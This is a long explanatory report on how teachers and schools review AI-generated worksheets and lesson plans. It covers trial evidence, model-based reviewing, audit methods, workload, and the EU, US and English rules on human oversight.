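A trial in Bogotá gave mathematics teachers in low-income public schools a planning tool called ShaIA and much more support than the Turkish teachers had. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) describes an introductory session, three workshops, four school visits and three webinars. Before ShaIA writes a lesson plan, the teacher states the learning objective and picks 10 to 15 factors that matter in the class, such as having pupils who don't speak Spanish, which gives the model much of the information that a one-line request leaves out.

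Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* reports that after about three months, pupils in schools with the tool scored around 0.2 standard deviations higher in mathematics than those in schools without it, with raw scores of 34.8% and 31.6%. This result is promising but provisional, because it comes from 29 of the 158 schools, which the researchers did not choose at random, and some schools had declined the tool or switched groups. A second estimate of about 0.4 compares only schools within the same randomisation block, but it relies on eight schools in four blocks, and only one block kept its original assignment. Teachers also reported little change in how they taught, so it is unclear what produced the gain.

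The strongest positive result comes from universities. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors built practice tutors, coaches that ask questions before giving answers, and simulated clients for students to interview. The trial covered 7,200 students, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term.

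Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Engagement and satisfaction did not change significantly. The satisfaction estimate was −0.11 (interval −0.31 to 0.10), so a small drop like the one in Turkish students' motivation remains possible.

These instructors controlled the design of their tools and could refine them during the term, but students used many of the tools without anyone checking each reply first. Control over the design did not guarantee a good fit. About a fifth of the 1,157 students who suggested improvements wanted closer alignment with the course, and one instructor rewrote a prompt several times, but the tool still answered discussion questions. The redesign itself may also explain part of the gain, since an instructor who spends weeks thinking about where students get stuck might teach better even without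 AI.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a British trial of LearnLM in which human tutors checked every message the model wrote. Pupils who received these messages did at least as well as those who had human tutors alone. No group received unchecked messages, so we can't tell how much the checking mattered.

Walker and colleagues cite earlier research in which real-time AI suggestions helped lower-rated and less experienced tutors most, the opposite of the Turkish pattern. They suggest the difference may come from what the tools produce and how much expertise it takes to judge it. A tutor can assess one suggested question in seconds but needs to know the course, the pupils and what comes next to assess a lesson plan.

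### What trial would isolate the effect of review?

A trial of teacher review has to keep the AI material the same and vary only what teachers do with it. Researchers could generate one set of worksheets and lesson plans for a six-week unit on fractions, then randomly assign classes to three groups. Teachers in the first group would use the drafts unedited. Those in the second would review them in their usual way, and those in the third would review them with a structured aid, such as a checklist that makes them solve every exercise. Comparing the first and second groups would show the effect of ordinary review, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the aid. A fourth group using the school's usual materials would show whether any version was worth using.

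Storing the drafts matters because teachers who expect to review a worksheet might write a different prompt. Experts should count the faults before and after review. No gain in learning would be expected if teachers removed few faults, but if they removed most of them and scores still didn't rise, those faults may not have mattered much. The researchers would have to screen every draft for harmful content and, after the final test, correct any false answers with pupils.

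Review can help by changing the worksheet and by preparing the teacher to teach it. Some classes in the second group could use drafts that a colleague had reviewed, to separate these two effects. Swapping drafts would also test Sungu's explanation. If weaker teachers' classes improve when they get drafts edited by stronger teachers, the editing matters. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the pupils or the teaching.

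Such a trial would need many classes, because pupils in one class share a teacher and tend to have similar results. The earlier sample-size formula therefore needs an extra factor:

n = (15.7 / d²) × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is now the number of pupils per group, m is the number in a class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and ρ = 0.15, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 73 classes per group. Detecting one of 0.13, the size of the Turkish exam effect, takes about 171.

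A trial could instead rotate the versions within each class, so that pupils get unreviewed material on one topic and reviewed material on the next. This would need far fewer schools. The LearnLM trial varied the type of support in a similar way and needed five. Rotation suits short tests on each topic, but it can't show how a whole term of unreviewed material affects motivation.

Neither of the trials under way tests whether teachers' review of AI output affects what students learn. *The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning* (Biehl, 2026) is a registered trial of three AI platforms for mathematics teachers in 400 Dominican schools. Its main outcome is end-of-year exams, but it does not vary how teachers review the output. *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* (Education Endowment Foundation) describes a trial in English colleges that will randomly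 give some subject departments guidance on using Copilot from February 2027. The researchers will collect lesson materials from about half the teachers, which could show whether guidance changes what teachers produce, but the planned comparison covers planning time and the quality of materials, not what students learn.

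## How should instructor review be organised?

No published trial appears to have tested a complete procedure for reviewing AI-made resources, so a school has to build one from evidence about individual steps. The order below puts most of the steps that take little effort first, so the teacher has fewer and better drafts to read.

1. Write down the learning outcome and the evidence about the learner, such as a reading score and recent mistakes, before opening the chatbot. Without this, the teacher has nothing to compare the draft with.
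2. Leave out names, family income and other demographic details that the teaching does not need, because a model may treat them as signs of ability.
3. Search a vetted catalogue and generate only what it lacks. The items in it exist, and someone has already read them.
4. Run automatic checks on links, titles, arithmetic and reading grade. Software can do this for every item in seconds.
5. Read what is left. Start with the outcome, since a worksheet on the wrong topic needs no further checking, then judge correctness, level and viewpoint.
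6. Record what changed and why, so that colleagues don't have to find the same fault again.
7. Ask a colleague to check a sample of the released items, because reviewers can't count the faults they missed.
8. Leave paired tests for bias to the school or the vendor, since one teacher sees too few outputs to detect a small difference.

### What does preparation add?

Preparation may be the easiest way to improve a draft. In *Instructional Agents*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which copies of a language model play roles such as course designer and teaching assistant, and together write a university course. Five instructors per course rated the results for five computing courses from 1 to 5, with higher scores for material that needed less revision. The table shows their average ratings across the five courses.

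| What the instructor did | Time (minutes) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the course name or topic | 0 | 3.0 |
| Supplied existing course information at the start | 10–15 | 3.5 |
| Commented on finished drafts | 20–30 | 3.5 |
| Supplied information and commented at every stage | 30–45 | 3.7 |

Supplying information at the start took about half as long as commenting on drafts and worked just as well. The times cover steering the system but not a final check, since nobody could closely read a whole course's slides, scripts and tests in 45 minutes.

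Preparation also gives the teacher a standard for judging the draft. Farooq and colleagues interviewed Pakistani teachers, one of whom generated a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. Another failed twice to teach a lesson with AI support, then made it a rule to read the textbook first and use AI only after understanding the topic. Common Sense Media advises teachers to upload their existing lesson plans and curriculum guides before asking for anything new.

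A vetted catalogue saves work only if the vetting covered what the teacher needs. Someone may have checked a fractions worksheet for errors without checking whether a weak reader could follow it. Ranking resources by embeddings can put the most promising ones first, but the teacher still has to read them.

### Can another model do the reviewing?

Software can check whether a link works or a sum is correct, because each has a definite answer. The quality of a lesson is harder to judge, and developers often ask another language model to score it.

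Yao and colleagues tried this on their own courses. The model reviewers gave nearly everything a score between 2.9 and 3.1 out of 5, too narrow a range to separate good lessons from bad ones, while the instructors used much more of the scale. Some of the spread in the instructors' scores may have come from disagreement among them, but in all five courses they gave higher average ratings to the material that instructors had helped to shape.

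Models also differ in how strictly they score. In *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models scored 12 school science units from 0 to 3 on nine criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.96, GPT-4o 2.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 2.18. Two experts agreed with 87% of Gemini's scores and 37% of Claude's. But the researchers had deliberately chosen high-quality units, so a program that gave everything a 3 would probably have agreed with the experts about as often as Gemini did, and the study can't show which model would catch a bad unit.

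The experts preferred the models' written reasoning to the scores, and agreed with 82% of Claude's reasoning. A teacher could therefore use a model's comments as a list of places to check and ignore its overall mark. Asking the model for possible faults is safer than asking for reasons to approve, because tutors in Chen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong verdicts when the AI explained them.

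The instructions given to a reviewer also matter. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that telling two models to verify what they read raised the share of errors they detected in research manuscripts from 12.1% to 22.2%, though they still missed almost four in five. Neither model was among the strongest, so current models may well do better.

A second model can find faults that the first one misses. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 30 texts (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%, which still left more than two in five undetected. The mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come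 from the other model being a better reviewer rather than from combining two models.

### How many faults get past two checks?

The figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how two checks combine. Suppose a model produces 100 resources, of which 50 are unsuitable. An automatic filter stops 60% of the unsuitable ones, and the teacher then stops 70% of those that remain. Neither rejects anything suitable. The number of unsuitable resources that reach pupils is

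U × (1 − f) × (1 − t) = 50 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6,

where U is the number of unsuitable resources at the start, f is the filter's catch rate and t is the teacher's catch rate on what the filter lets through. The teacher releases 56 resources, the 50 suitable ones and these 6.

Now suppose the teacher trusts the filter and reads less carefully, so that t falls to 40%. Twice as many unsuitable resources get through.

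| Arrangement | Filter stops | Teacher stops | Slip through | Released | Unsuitable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone, catching 70% | – | 35 | 15 | 65 | 23% |
| Filter, then teacher catching 70% | 30 | 14 | 6 | 56 | 11% |
| Filter, then teacher catching 40% | 30 | 8 | 12 | 62 | 19% |

The filter is still worth having in the last row, because the careful teacher working alone lets through 15. It would stop benefiting pupils only if the teacher's catch rate on the remaining items fell below 25%. A real filter would also reject some good resources, which the teacher would have to spend time replacing.

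### Why might both checks miss the same faults?

The most doubtful assumption is that the teacher catches 70% of the faults the filter leaves. A teacher who catches 70% of the faults in an ordinary batch may catch a much smaller share once the filter has removed the obvious ones.

On her own, the teacher would catch 35 of the 50 unsuitable resources. In the extreme case, all 30 that the filter catches are among those 35. She can then catch only 5 of the remaining 20, so she misses 15, as many as with no filter. The filter saves her some reading but doesn't protect pupils any better, even if she reads as carefully as before.

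The filter and the teacher may catch many of the same faults, because a fault that is easy for software to detect is often easy for a person to detect. They may also rely on the same evidence. If both compare the final answer with the key, both will pass the circuit explanation described earlier, which reached the right angle by a wrong method.

The problem is worse if the teacher asks a chatbot for a second opinion. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten model judges made the same mistakes and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information gives

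10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Ten agreeing models are therefore worth about three and a half independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a model built specifically for making decisions tended to make mistakes on the same items as language models. Passing items from one kind of judge to the other brought little improvement.

Rules that require models to agree can therefore mislead. *Mitigating AI Risks in Computing Education via LLM-Driven Lecture Video Curation* (2026) accepts an average rating only if three models' scores lie within one point of each other on a five-point scale. Models that give everything about a 3, as Yao and colleagues' reviewers did, would pass that test however good or bad the lesson was.

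Instructor review works best when the software and the teacher check different things. Software can test the links and recompute the sums, while the teacher works through the method and judges whether it teaches the intended outcome. The screen should list what the software tested, because a green tick marked "passed" can lead the teacher to assume that it tested everything.

### How should a teacher read a draft?

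A teacher can cover the answer key and solve the exercises before looking at it. This is a simple form of cognitive forcing, in which people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's output. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises research showing that forcing reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But in an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias.

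Once the teacher has formed a judgement, how it is combined with the AI's also matters. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements using more than 41,000 human judgements on skin lesions, fake reviews, news headlines and other subjects. In one, people saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. Separate judging was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall.

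A school reviewing worksheets cares most about the cases where the AI is wrong, and in those cases separate judging was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the AI's advice. People and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, and when they agreed, nobody checked the answer again. Separate judging was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and the second person often confirmed its answer. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no advice did about five points better than people who saw it.

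Although none of the ten datasets came from teaching, the results suggest that reviewers should solve the exercise unaided and then investigate every difference from the key, instead of taking a vote. They also suggest that agreement with the key doesn't prove that an explanation is sound.

Some faults appear only when the reader compares one part of a draft with another. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a generated lesson about choosing where to buy a drink. The text set a limit of ten minutes' walk and stated that all four shops met it, but the comparison table that followed contradicted this. A human reviewer caught the error, although each statement looked reasonable alone.

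It is hard to judge whether a resource matches a learning objective. In *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025), seven people made this judgement about multiple-choice questions. Their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A checklist question such as "Is this aligned?" will therefore get different answers from different teachers. "Which exercises make the pupil add fractions with different denominators?" is better because the reviewer has to identify specific exercises.

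Teachers can judge reading level and viewpoint more easily by comparison. They can put a new worksheet beside a text the pupil has already managed to read, or a generated account of a voyage beside one written from another side's point of view. Researchers do not appear to have tested checklists or required comparisons like these with teachers reviewing AI-made resources, so schools that adopt either should measure whether it helps.

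### How would a school know that review still works?

A label such as "checked by a teacher" can stay on a worksheet after the checking has become a formality. Dang and Nguyen (2026) raise this risk in *Verified, not generated*, after studying a British university course in which a named tutor checked AI-made podcasts, question sheets and study guides before students saw them. Students said the tutor's name made them willing to use the material, so the label would have misled them if the tutor had stopped reading carefully. Dang and Nguyen recommend logging who checked each item, how long the check took and what changed.

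Missed faults don't appear in the log, so a colleague has to read some of the released resources. In the worked example with a careful teacher, 6 of the 56 released resources are unsuitable, and a random sample of ten has about a 71% chance of including at least one of them. With the careless teacher, 12 of 62 are unsuitable and the chance is 90%. The sample would contain an average of 1.1 unsuitable resources with the careful teacher and 1.9 with the careless one. One sample can show that faults are getting through, but a school would need to pool several to tell whether the reviewer has become less careful.

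A school could also test reviewers by adding known faults to their queues and removing them before release. It should tell teachers that it does this, or it will look like a trap. If a teacher caught 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Small tests like this are better for finding which faults people miss than for ranking teachers.

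Schools need the vendor's help to check for bias between groups of learners. They should ask for paired tests, which compare the recommendations given to learners who differ only in group, and for these to be repeated whenever the vendor changes the model. The results should state any gaps in ordinary units, such as reading grade levels.

### How much work does review take?

Teachers who regularly use AI describe a lot of work correcting its output. In *When the prompting stops*, Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson interviewed 57 teachers in eight schools in Sweden and Australia, who reported checking, reworking and sometimes discarding what the tools produced. Duggan reports in *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material* that most of the teachers saw the irony of spending so much effort on something that was supposed to save it.

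Much of the review work involved checking whether material suited the local curriculum and students, rather than correcting factual errors. An Australian legal studies teacher found that AI-written questions used task words that never appear in the local exam, and that the tool's output did not reflect how the state of Victoria defines the principles of justice. Teachers also tried to anticipate how a particular class would react. Prompting the tool further often made the text blander.

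In the British tutoring trial, tutors edited or rewrote 926 of the model's drafts, but very few of the changes corrected facts. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that 44% of the edits changed the pace, often because a pupil who already had the answer was losing patience with further questions. Another 20% changed the tone. More accurate models will therefore remove only part of the work of reviewing.

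Selwyn and colleagues did not measure the time teachers spent, and teachers may remember their most tiresome cases best. Dang and Nguyen report one tutor's estimate that producing and checking a weekly set took about 30 minutes, or 2.5 hours over five weeks. That total comes to about 1.8 minutes for each of the 85 students, and a larger class would not increase the total time. The system wrote only from the course's slides and readings, so the tutor could check definitions, terminology and quiz answers against known documents. Open-ended chatbot output would probably take longer to check.

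The students' results were encouraging but hard to interpret. Only the second half of the course had the new materials. In that half, the number of students scoring below 60% fell from 20 in the previous year's class to 9, out of 85 in each year. In the first half, it rose from 6 to 16, so students may have moved revision time from the first half to the second. The study also had no group with unchecked materials, so it can't show what the checking contributed.

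Teachers would duplicate less work if they shared reviewed items. If five teachers each spend half an hour checking the same worksheet, one careful check could save most of that time, although each teacher would still have to adapt the worksheet to a class. The school should also count review as part of someone's job. Dang and Nguyen warn that review could otherwise become unpaid work for junior staff on insecure contracts.

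### What should new teachers do?

Experienced teachers may fix a weak lesson so smoothly that nobody notices how weak it was. Mishra argues in *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* that novices lack the knowledge to see what needs fixing, and that courses on prompting won't teach it.

Evidence from medicine partly supports this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced, so experience helped but was far from enough. The Greek marking experiment found no clear benefit from experience.

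New teachers can start with the school's own curriculum and use AI for small changes, such as an extra set of exercises. They can check those against the textbook. When AI drafts a whole lesson or unit, an experienced colleague should read the draft too, and explain any corrections instead of just making them. This takes the colleague's time, but it teaches the new teacher what to look for.

### What if no teacher can look first?

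Student-facing tools can produce far more material than a teacher has time to read. In *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work*, Geisler and Kortemeyer (2025) gave 34 physics students in Zurich a chatbot that wrote practice problems on request. In 90-minute sessions, the students generated 543 problems, about 16 each. A class of 300 working at that rate would generate about 4,800, and a teacher would need 160 hours to read them at two minutes each.

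Geisler and Kortemeyer propose that the system write several candidate problems, have a model discard the defective ones and let the student choose among the rest. They found that a small set of checks could predict which problems students preferred. But preference is a weak standard for a safeguard, because students may choose a problem with an error they can't see.

In their own example, GPT-5.2 Thinking wrote a sound problem about a toy car on a looping track, then added an optional part with friction. A reviewer who checked only the main questions would have missed an error in the optional part, which used N ≈ mg + mv²/R for the force between the track and the car all the way round. The formula holds at the bottom of the loop, but at the top gravity pulls the car towards the centre, so the force is mv²/R − mg.

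In the safest design, teachers or the publisher review and approve a pool of a few hundred exercises in advance, and the model only chooses which one comes next. A pool can't cover every request, so a tool might also change the numbers in approved problems, as long as ordinary software computes the answers and rejects absurd values. The model could then write its own text only for hints on problems with known solutions. Blocking optional extras would have prevented the error with the toy car.

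With these limits, a student who has finished the pool, or who wants a problem about an unusual mistake, gets less help than an unrestricted chatbot could give. The limits are probably still worthwhile for a twelve-year-old working alone, but may not be for a university student who can check an answer with a tutor.

Alerts can catch some of the remaining problems. A tool can notify the teacher if many pupils fail the same new item, if a pupil disputes an answer or if the conversation leaves the subject. The tool shouldn't depend on pupils to spot errors. In *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), 7 of 18 students said they could tell only sometimes or rarely when an AI explanation was wrong.

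Alerts about pupils themselves need more caution. *When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair* (Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 26 American teachers. One teacher objected that a system can mark quiet pupils as disengaged when they are listening. Every false alarm takes up the teacher's time, and a teacher who gets many of them may stop reading the correct alerts too.

Audits after use should cover a random sample as well as the items that triggered alerts, because errors that nobody notices don't trigger alerts. The tool should also record who saw each item. If an audit finds that an explanation taught the wrong method, the school can correct the mistake with those pupils as well as delete the explanation.

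### Can low-stakes material get a lighter check?

The case for lighter review of low-stakes material is that teachers have limited attention. A wrong answer in a five-minute warm-up does little harm if the class goes through it together, and may even prompt a useful discussion, but the same mistake in an exam can lower a pupil's grade. Time spent checking every warm-up leaves less for the exam, and a teacher who has to review everything in full may end up reading none of it carefully.

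Low-stakes items are the most numerous, and pupils often use them alone. A faulty explanation in homework can teach a pupil a wrong method that they repeat for weeks. Small slants, such as text that is always slightly too simple, can also add up, and a school that reviews only high-stakes items would miss the pattern.

How closely an instructor reviews an item should depend on what happens after the pupil gets it. If the teacher will work through it in class, a quick read and the automatic checks are probably enough. For homework with an answer key, the instructor should solve every exercise in full, however minor it seems. The instructor should check the viewpoint of anything that presents a contested event or describes a group of people. Common Sense Media advises against using AI at all to write behaviour plans or the individual education plans of disabled pupils, because these depend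 on information gathered from several sources over a long time.

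## What do laws and official guidance require?

No general law in the European Union, the United States or England appears to require teachers to check every AI-made worksheet. The EU's binding duty of human oversight covers only some AI systems and does not apply until December 2027. England sets out the teacher's duty in official guidance. The United States relies mainly on civil rights statutes passed decades before chatbots, and its Education Department withdrew a guidance document on AI bias in December 2026.

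### Which recommenders does the EU treat as high-risk?

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text, which lists four such uses in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing which level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. "Learning outcomes" here means what a student has learned, not what a course is meant to teach. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use intended by its provider, usually the company that developed it.

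A tutoring platform that marks a child's fractions answers and picks the next exercise seems to fall under the second use, because that entry includes results used "to steer the learning process". But in the examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, whether a tool is high-risk depends more on grading. One example is a learning assistant that reports on a student's strengths and weaknesses after each unit. The Commission calls it high-risk because teachers also use the reports to decide final grades. Another is a companion for pupils with conditions such as dyslexia or autism, which adjusts materials and pace as they work. The Commission doesn't class it as high-risk because it isn't intended for grading or assessing learning.

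The tutoring platform falls between these examples because it assesses the child but may never affect a grade. The Act's wording doesn't mention grades, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the second example. The exclusion also raises a concern about bias. In the audits, models often wrote simpler text for students described as disabled, and a companion of this kind is likely to know the pupil's diagnosis.

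A tool that sets a learner's level is more clearly high-risk. The Commission puts software that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class in this category even when the recommendation goes to a teacher, so giving the teacher the final say doesn't exempt a tool. Software that only lowers the reading grade of one worksheet probably isn't high-risk, because the entry concerns the level of education, not the difficulty of a single text.

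A tool that only suggests reading or drafts worksheets for a teacher matches none of the four uses. The Commission also excludes platforms that recommend degree programmes and institutions to school students, because the students make their own decisions. Benedetto et al. and Shailya et al. found differences by gender and economic class in this type of advice, so some of the best-documented bias is in a kind of tool that has no high-risk duties.

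A listed system can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk and performs only a limited task, such as preparing material for a human assessment. The Commission's examples include a program that checks a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording without changing its difficulty. The provider must document its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the system. The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically. A learner model, which estimates a pupil's skills from past answers, probably does this.

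The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on these distinctions by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. The guidelines and examples show how the Commission interprets the law, but the EU's Court of Justice is the final authority on what it means.

### What does the oversight article ask for?

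Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires the design to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to act on.

Awareness is a weak requirement, because the Greek teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague and still left much of its harsh mark in place. A provider might try to satisfy the article with an on-screen warning, but hiding the recommendation until the teacher has made a judgement could be more effective.

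Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a school. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This requires more than telling a teacher to check the output. A school would break the rule if the teacher was untrained and had no power to reject a recommendation.

### When do the EU rules apply?

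The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education uses but did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* warns that commentary giving the old date is now wrong.

The duties apply to systems already on the market by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a state school counts as a public authority, its existing placement tool must comply by then, while a private school could keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely without complying. Vendors often replace the model inside a product, and it isn't clear whether that alone would count as a significant change.

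Schools and developers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since the July amendment they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, and those with older products had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark can identify a worksheet as AI-generated, but it doesn't show whether anyone has read it.

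The amendment also lets developers and schools process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. A paired test can use invented pupils, so it rarely needs this permission, which matters more to a school checking whether its real pupils received different material. The amendment creates no obligation to check tools outside the high-risk list for bias.

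### What did the United States withdraw?

The US Education Department announced on 3 December 2026 that it was rescinding 118 guidance documents. It called them "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" and said it wanted to curb federal micromanagement (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). A month earlier, the Education and Justice departments had declared seven civil rights documents no longer enforceable (Walsh, 2026, *What a Trump Admin. Review of Civil Rights Guidance May Mean*).

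*Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that one of the 118 documents dealt with AI bias in schools. It was most likely *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the department's Office for Civil Rights issued in November 2024. That document used hypothetical cases to show when a school's use of AI might lead to an investigation. In one, software for detecting AI-written essays wrongly flagged the work of students who were still learning English.

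Guidance of this kind explains how a department interprets the law, and withdrawing it does not repeal the law. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act still bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in schools that take federal money, and Title IX bars discrimination by sex. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act still protect disabled students. When the U.S. Department of Education (2026) rescinded some older guidelines on vocational education in July, it stated that schools' duties under civil rights law were unaffected.

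### Does unequal material still break federal rules?

A change to the Title VI regulations in July 2026 may matter more than the loss of the AI document. Previously, the department could act against a policy with a disparate impact, meaning it harmed one racial group more than others without intent to discriminate. The department will now act only on intentional discrimination, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The change took effect immediately, without public comment.

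The U.S. Department of Education argued that the old provisions let demographic data alone establish a violation. Sixty civil rights and education groups replied that discrimination is not always explicit and that courts have recognised this for decades. The old rule allowed comparisons of the racial make-up of advanced classes, for example, according to *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (Ma, 2026).

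This affects income bias, the most consistent bias in the audits. The federal civil rights statutes do not protect students on the basis of income, but a bias against poorer students also falls more heavily on Black students in districts where they are more likely to be poor. Disparate impact was the obvious way to challenge that under Title VI. Only the department could use it, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can sue under the statute only over intentional discrimination.

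Differences caused directly by a name or a stated race are harder to classify. A paired test can show that the software treats "Annie" and "Lakeesha" differently, but liability depends on the school's intent, and a school that never ran the test can plausibly deny that it meant to discriminate. A school that saw the results and kept using the software would have a weaker defence, so the narrower rule could discourage testing. The rule does not affect disability law, under which a school may still have to explain why a pupil who uses a wheelchair got an easier text.

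### What American guidance remains?

The department's main statement on AI in teaching materials is probably a letter it sent to schools in July 2025. The letter lets schools spend federal grants on AI-based instructional materials and tutoring, and says AI should support teachers, not replace them. It does not explain how a teacher should review a lesson.

Most other guidance comes from the states, and much of it is advisory. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026 but let them decide much of its content. An executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025) points out that the order alone cannot ban state regulation.

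### What does England expect?

England has the most detailed rules of the three for teaching products, but they are guidance and carry no penalties of their own. The standards in the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, mainly address developers and the suppliers that sell to schools. A supplier that builds on another company's model is responsible for ensuring that the model also meets the standards.

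The standards are stricter for pupils' products than for teachers' products. A tool that the twelve-year-old uses alone should filter harmful content, record prompts and replies, and alert staff to problems. It should start with hints and show a full solution only after the child makes a genuine attempt. A lesson planner for teachers does not have to do any of this, though it should still meet the standards on testing, privacy and complaints. It should also avoid "unjustified confidence", which would count against a chatbot that presents an invented workbook as real.

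Under the standards, suppliers should test their products with a realistic range of users and repeat safety tests before releasing a new version. They should also back their claims with robust evidence, which many of EdReports' ten American providers would struggle to do. No section specifically covers whether teaching content is correct or fits a course.

In *AI in schools and colleges* (2025), the Department for Education tells teachers to check that anything AI generates is accurate and appropriate, and adds that final responsibility "always rests with them and their school or college". The department took the same position in the 2023 version of *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*, before most of the current tools existed.

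Older laws also apply in England. The Equality Act 2010 covers indirect discrimination, which resembles the disparate impact test that the US department has dropped. As in the US, low income is not a protected characteristic. The Education Act 1996 requires the heads and governors of local-authority schools to take reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced presentation of political issues, even when a chatbot wrote the lesson.

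### Who is answerable for a faulty resource?

Under Australia's 2023 national framework for generative AI in schools, teachers and school leaders keep control of decisions that AI tools support and remain accountable for them, which is close to England's position. The table compares each party's main duties.

| Rules | Developer or supplier | School | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Must design for human oversight | Must appoint competent, supported overseers | No separate duty, but may be the overseer |
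| EU, other teaching tools | Must mark AI-generated content | Must support staff's AI literacy | None under the AI Act |
| US civil rights statutes | Usually not covered directly | Must not discriminate | Acts on the school's behalf |
| English guidance | Should meet the product standards | Shares final responsibility | Should check output; shares final responsibility |
| Australian framework | Not the main focus | Leaders accountable for decisions | Accountable for decisions |

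A European school can also take on the developer's duties without meaning to. If it adapts a general chatbot to place pupils in classes, the AI Act can treat the school as the provider of a high-risk system. Under the July amendment, the chatbot's developer then stops being the provider of that system. The developer doesn't have to hand over technical documentation if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

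### Does a duty to review protect learners or shift the blame?

The case for the duty is that the teacher is often the only person who knows what the class did last week and which mistakes a child keeps making, and a developer cannot check a worksheet against this knowledge. Holding a named person responsible also gives parents someone to ask and stops a school from blaming the software. Teachers already answer for worksheets they download or photocopy, and excusing them for AI-made ones would give them a reason to read those less carefully.

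The argument against making teachers responsible for checking AI output is that this duty protects learners only if teachers can carry it out. A teacher can recompute 1/2 + 1/3, but can't inspect the training data or generate the hundreds of explanations needed to detect a small gap between income groups. Experiments suggest that people miss or defer to many of a machine's mistakes even on simple tasks. If a school counts on AI to save planning time but sets none aside for checking, the teacher takes the blame for mistakes they had no time to catch. Tes' *DfE sets out how schools can ‘safely’ use AI* reports that school leaders' unions welcomed England's June 2025 guidance but asked for more investment.

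The second argument is strongest for tools that plan lessons and write worksheets. They match none of the uses on the EU's high-risk list, and England applies fewer standards to them than to products for pupils, so the teacher is the main check on what they produce. Yet only the EU's high-risk rules require schools to provide training, authority and support to the person who checks the output. Extending that requirement to these tools would answer much of the objection without removing the teacher's duty. Teachers would be responsible for faults they could reasonably have found in the time they had, and developers for faults that only large-scale testing can reveal.
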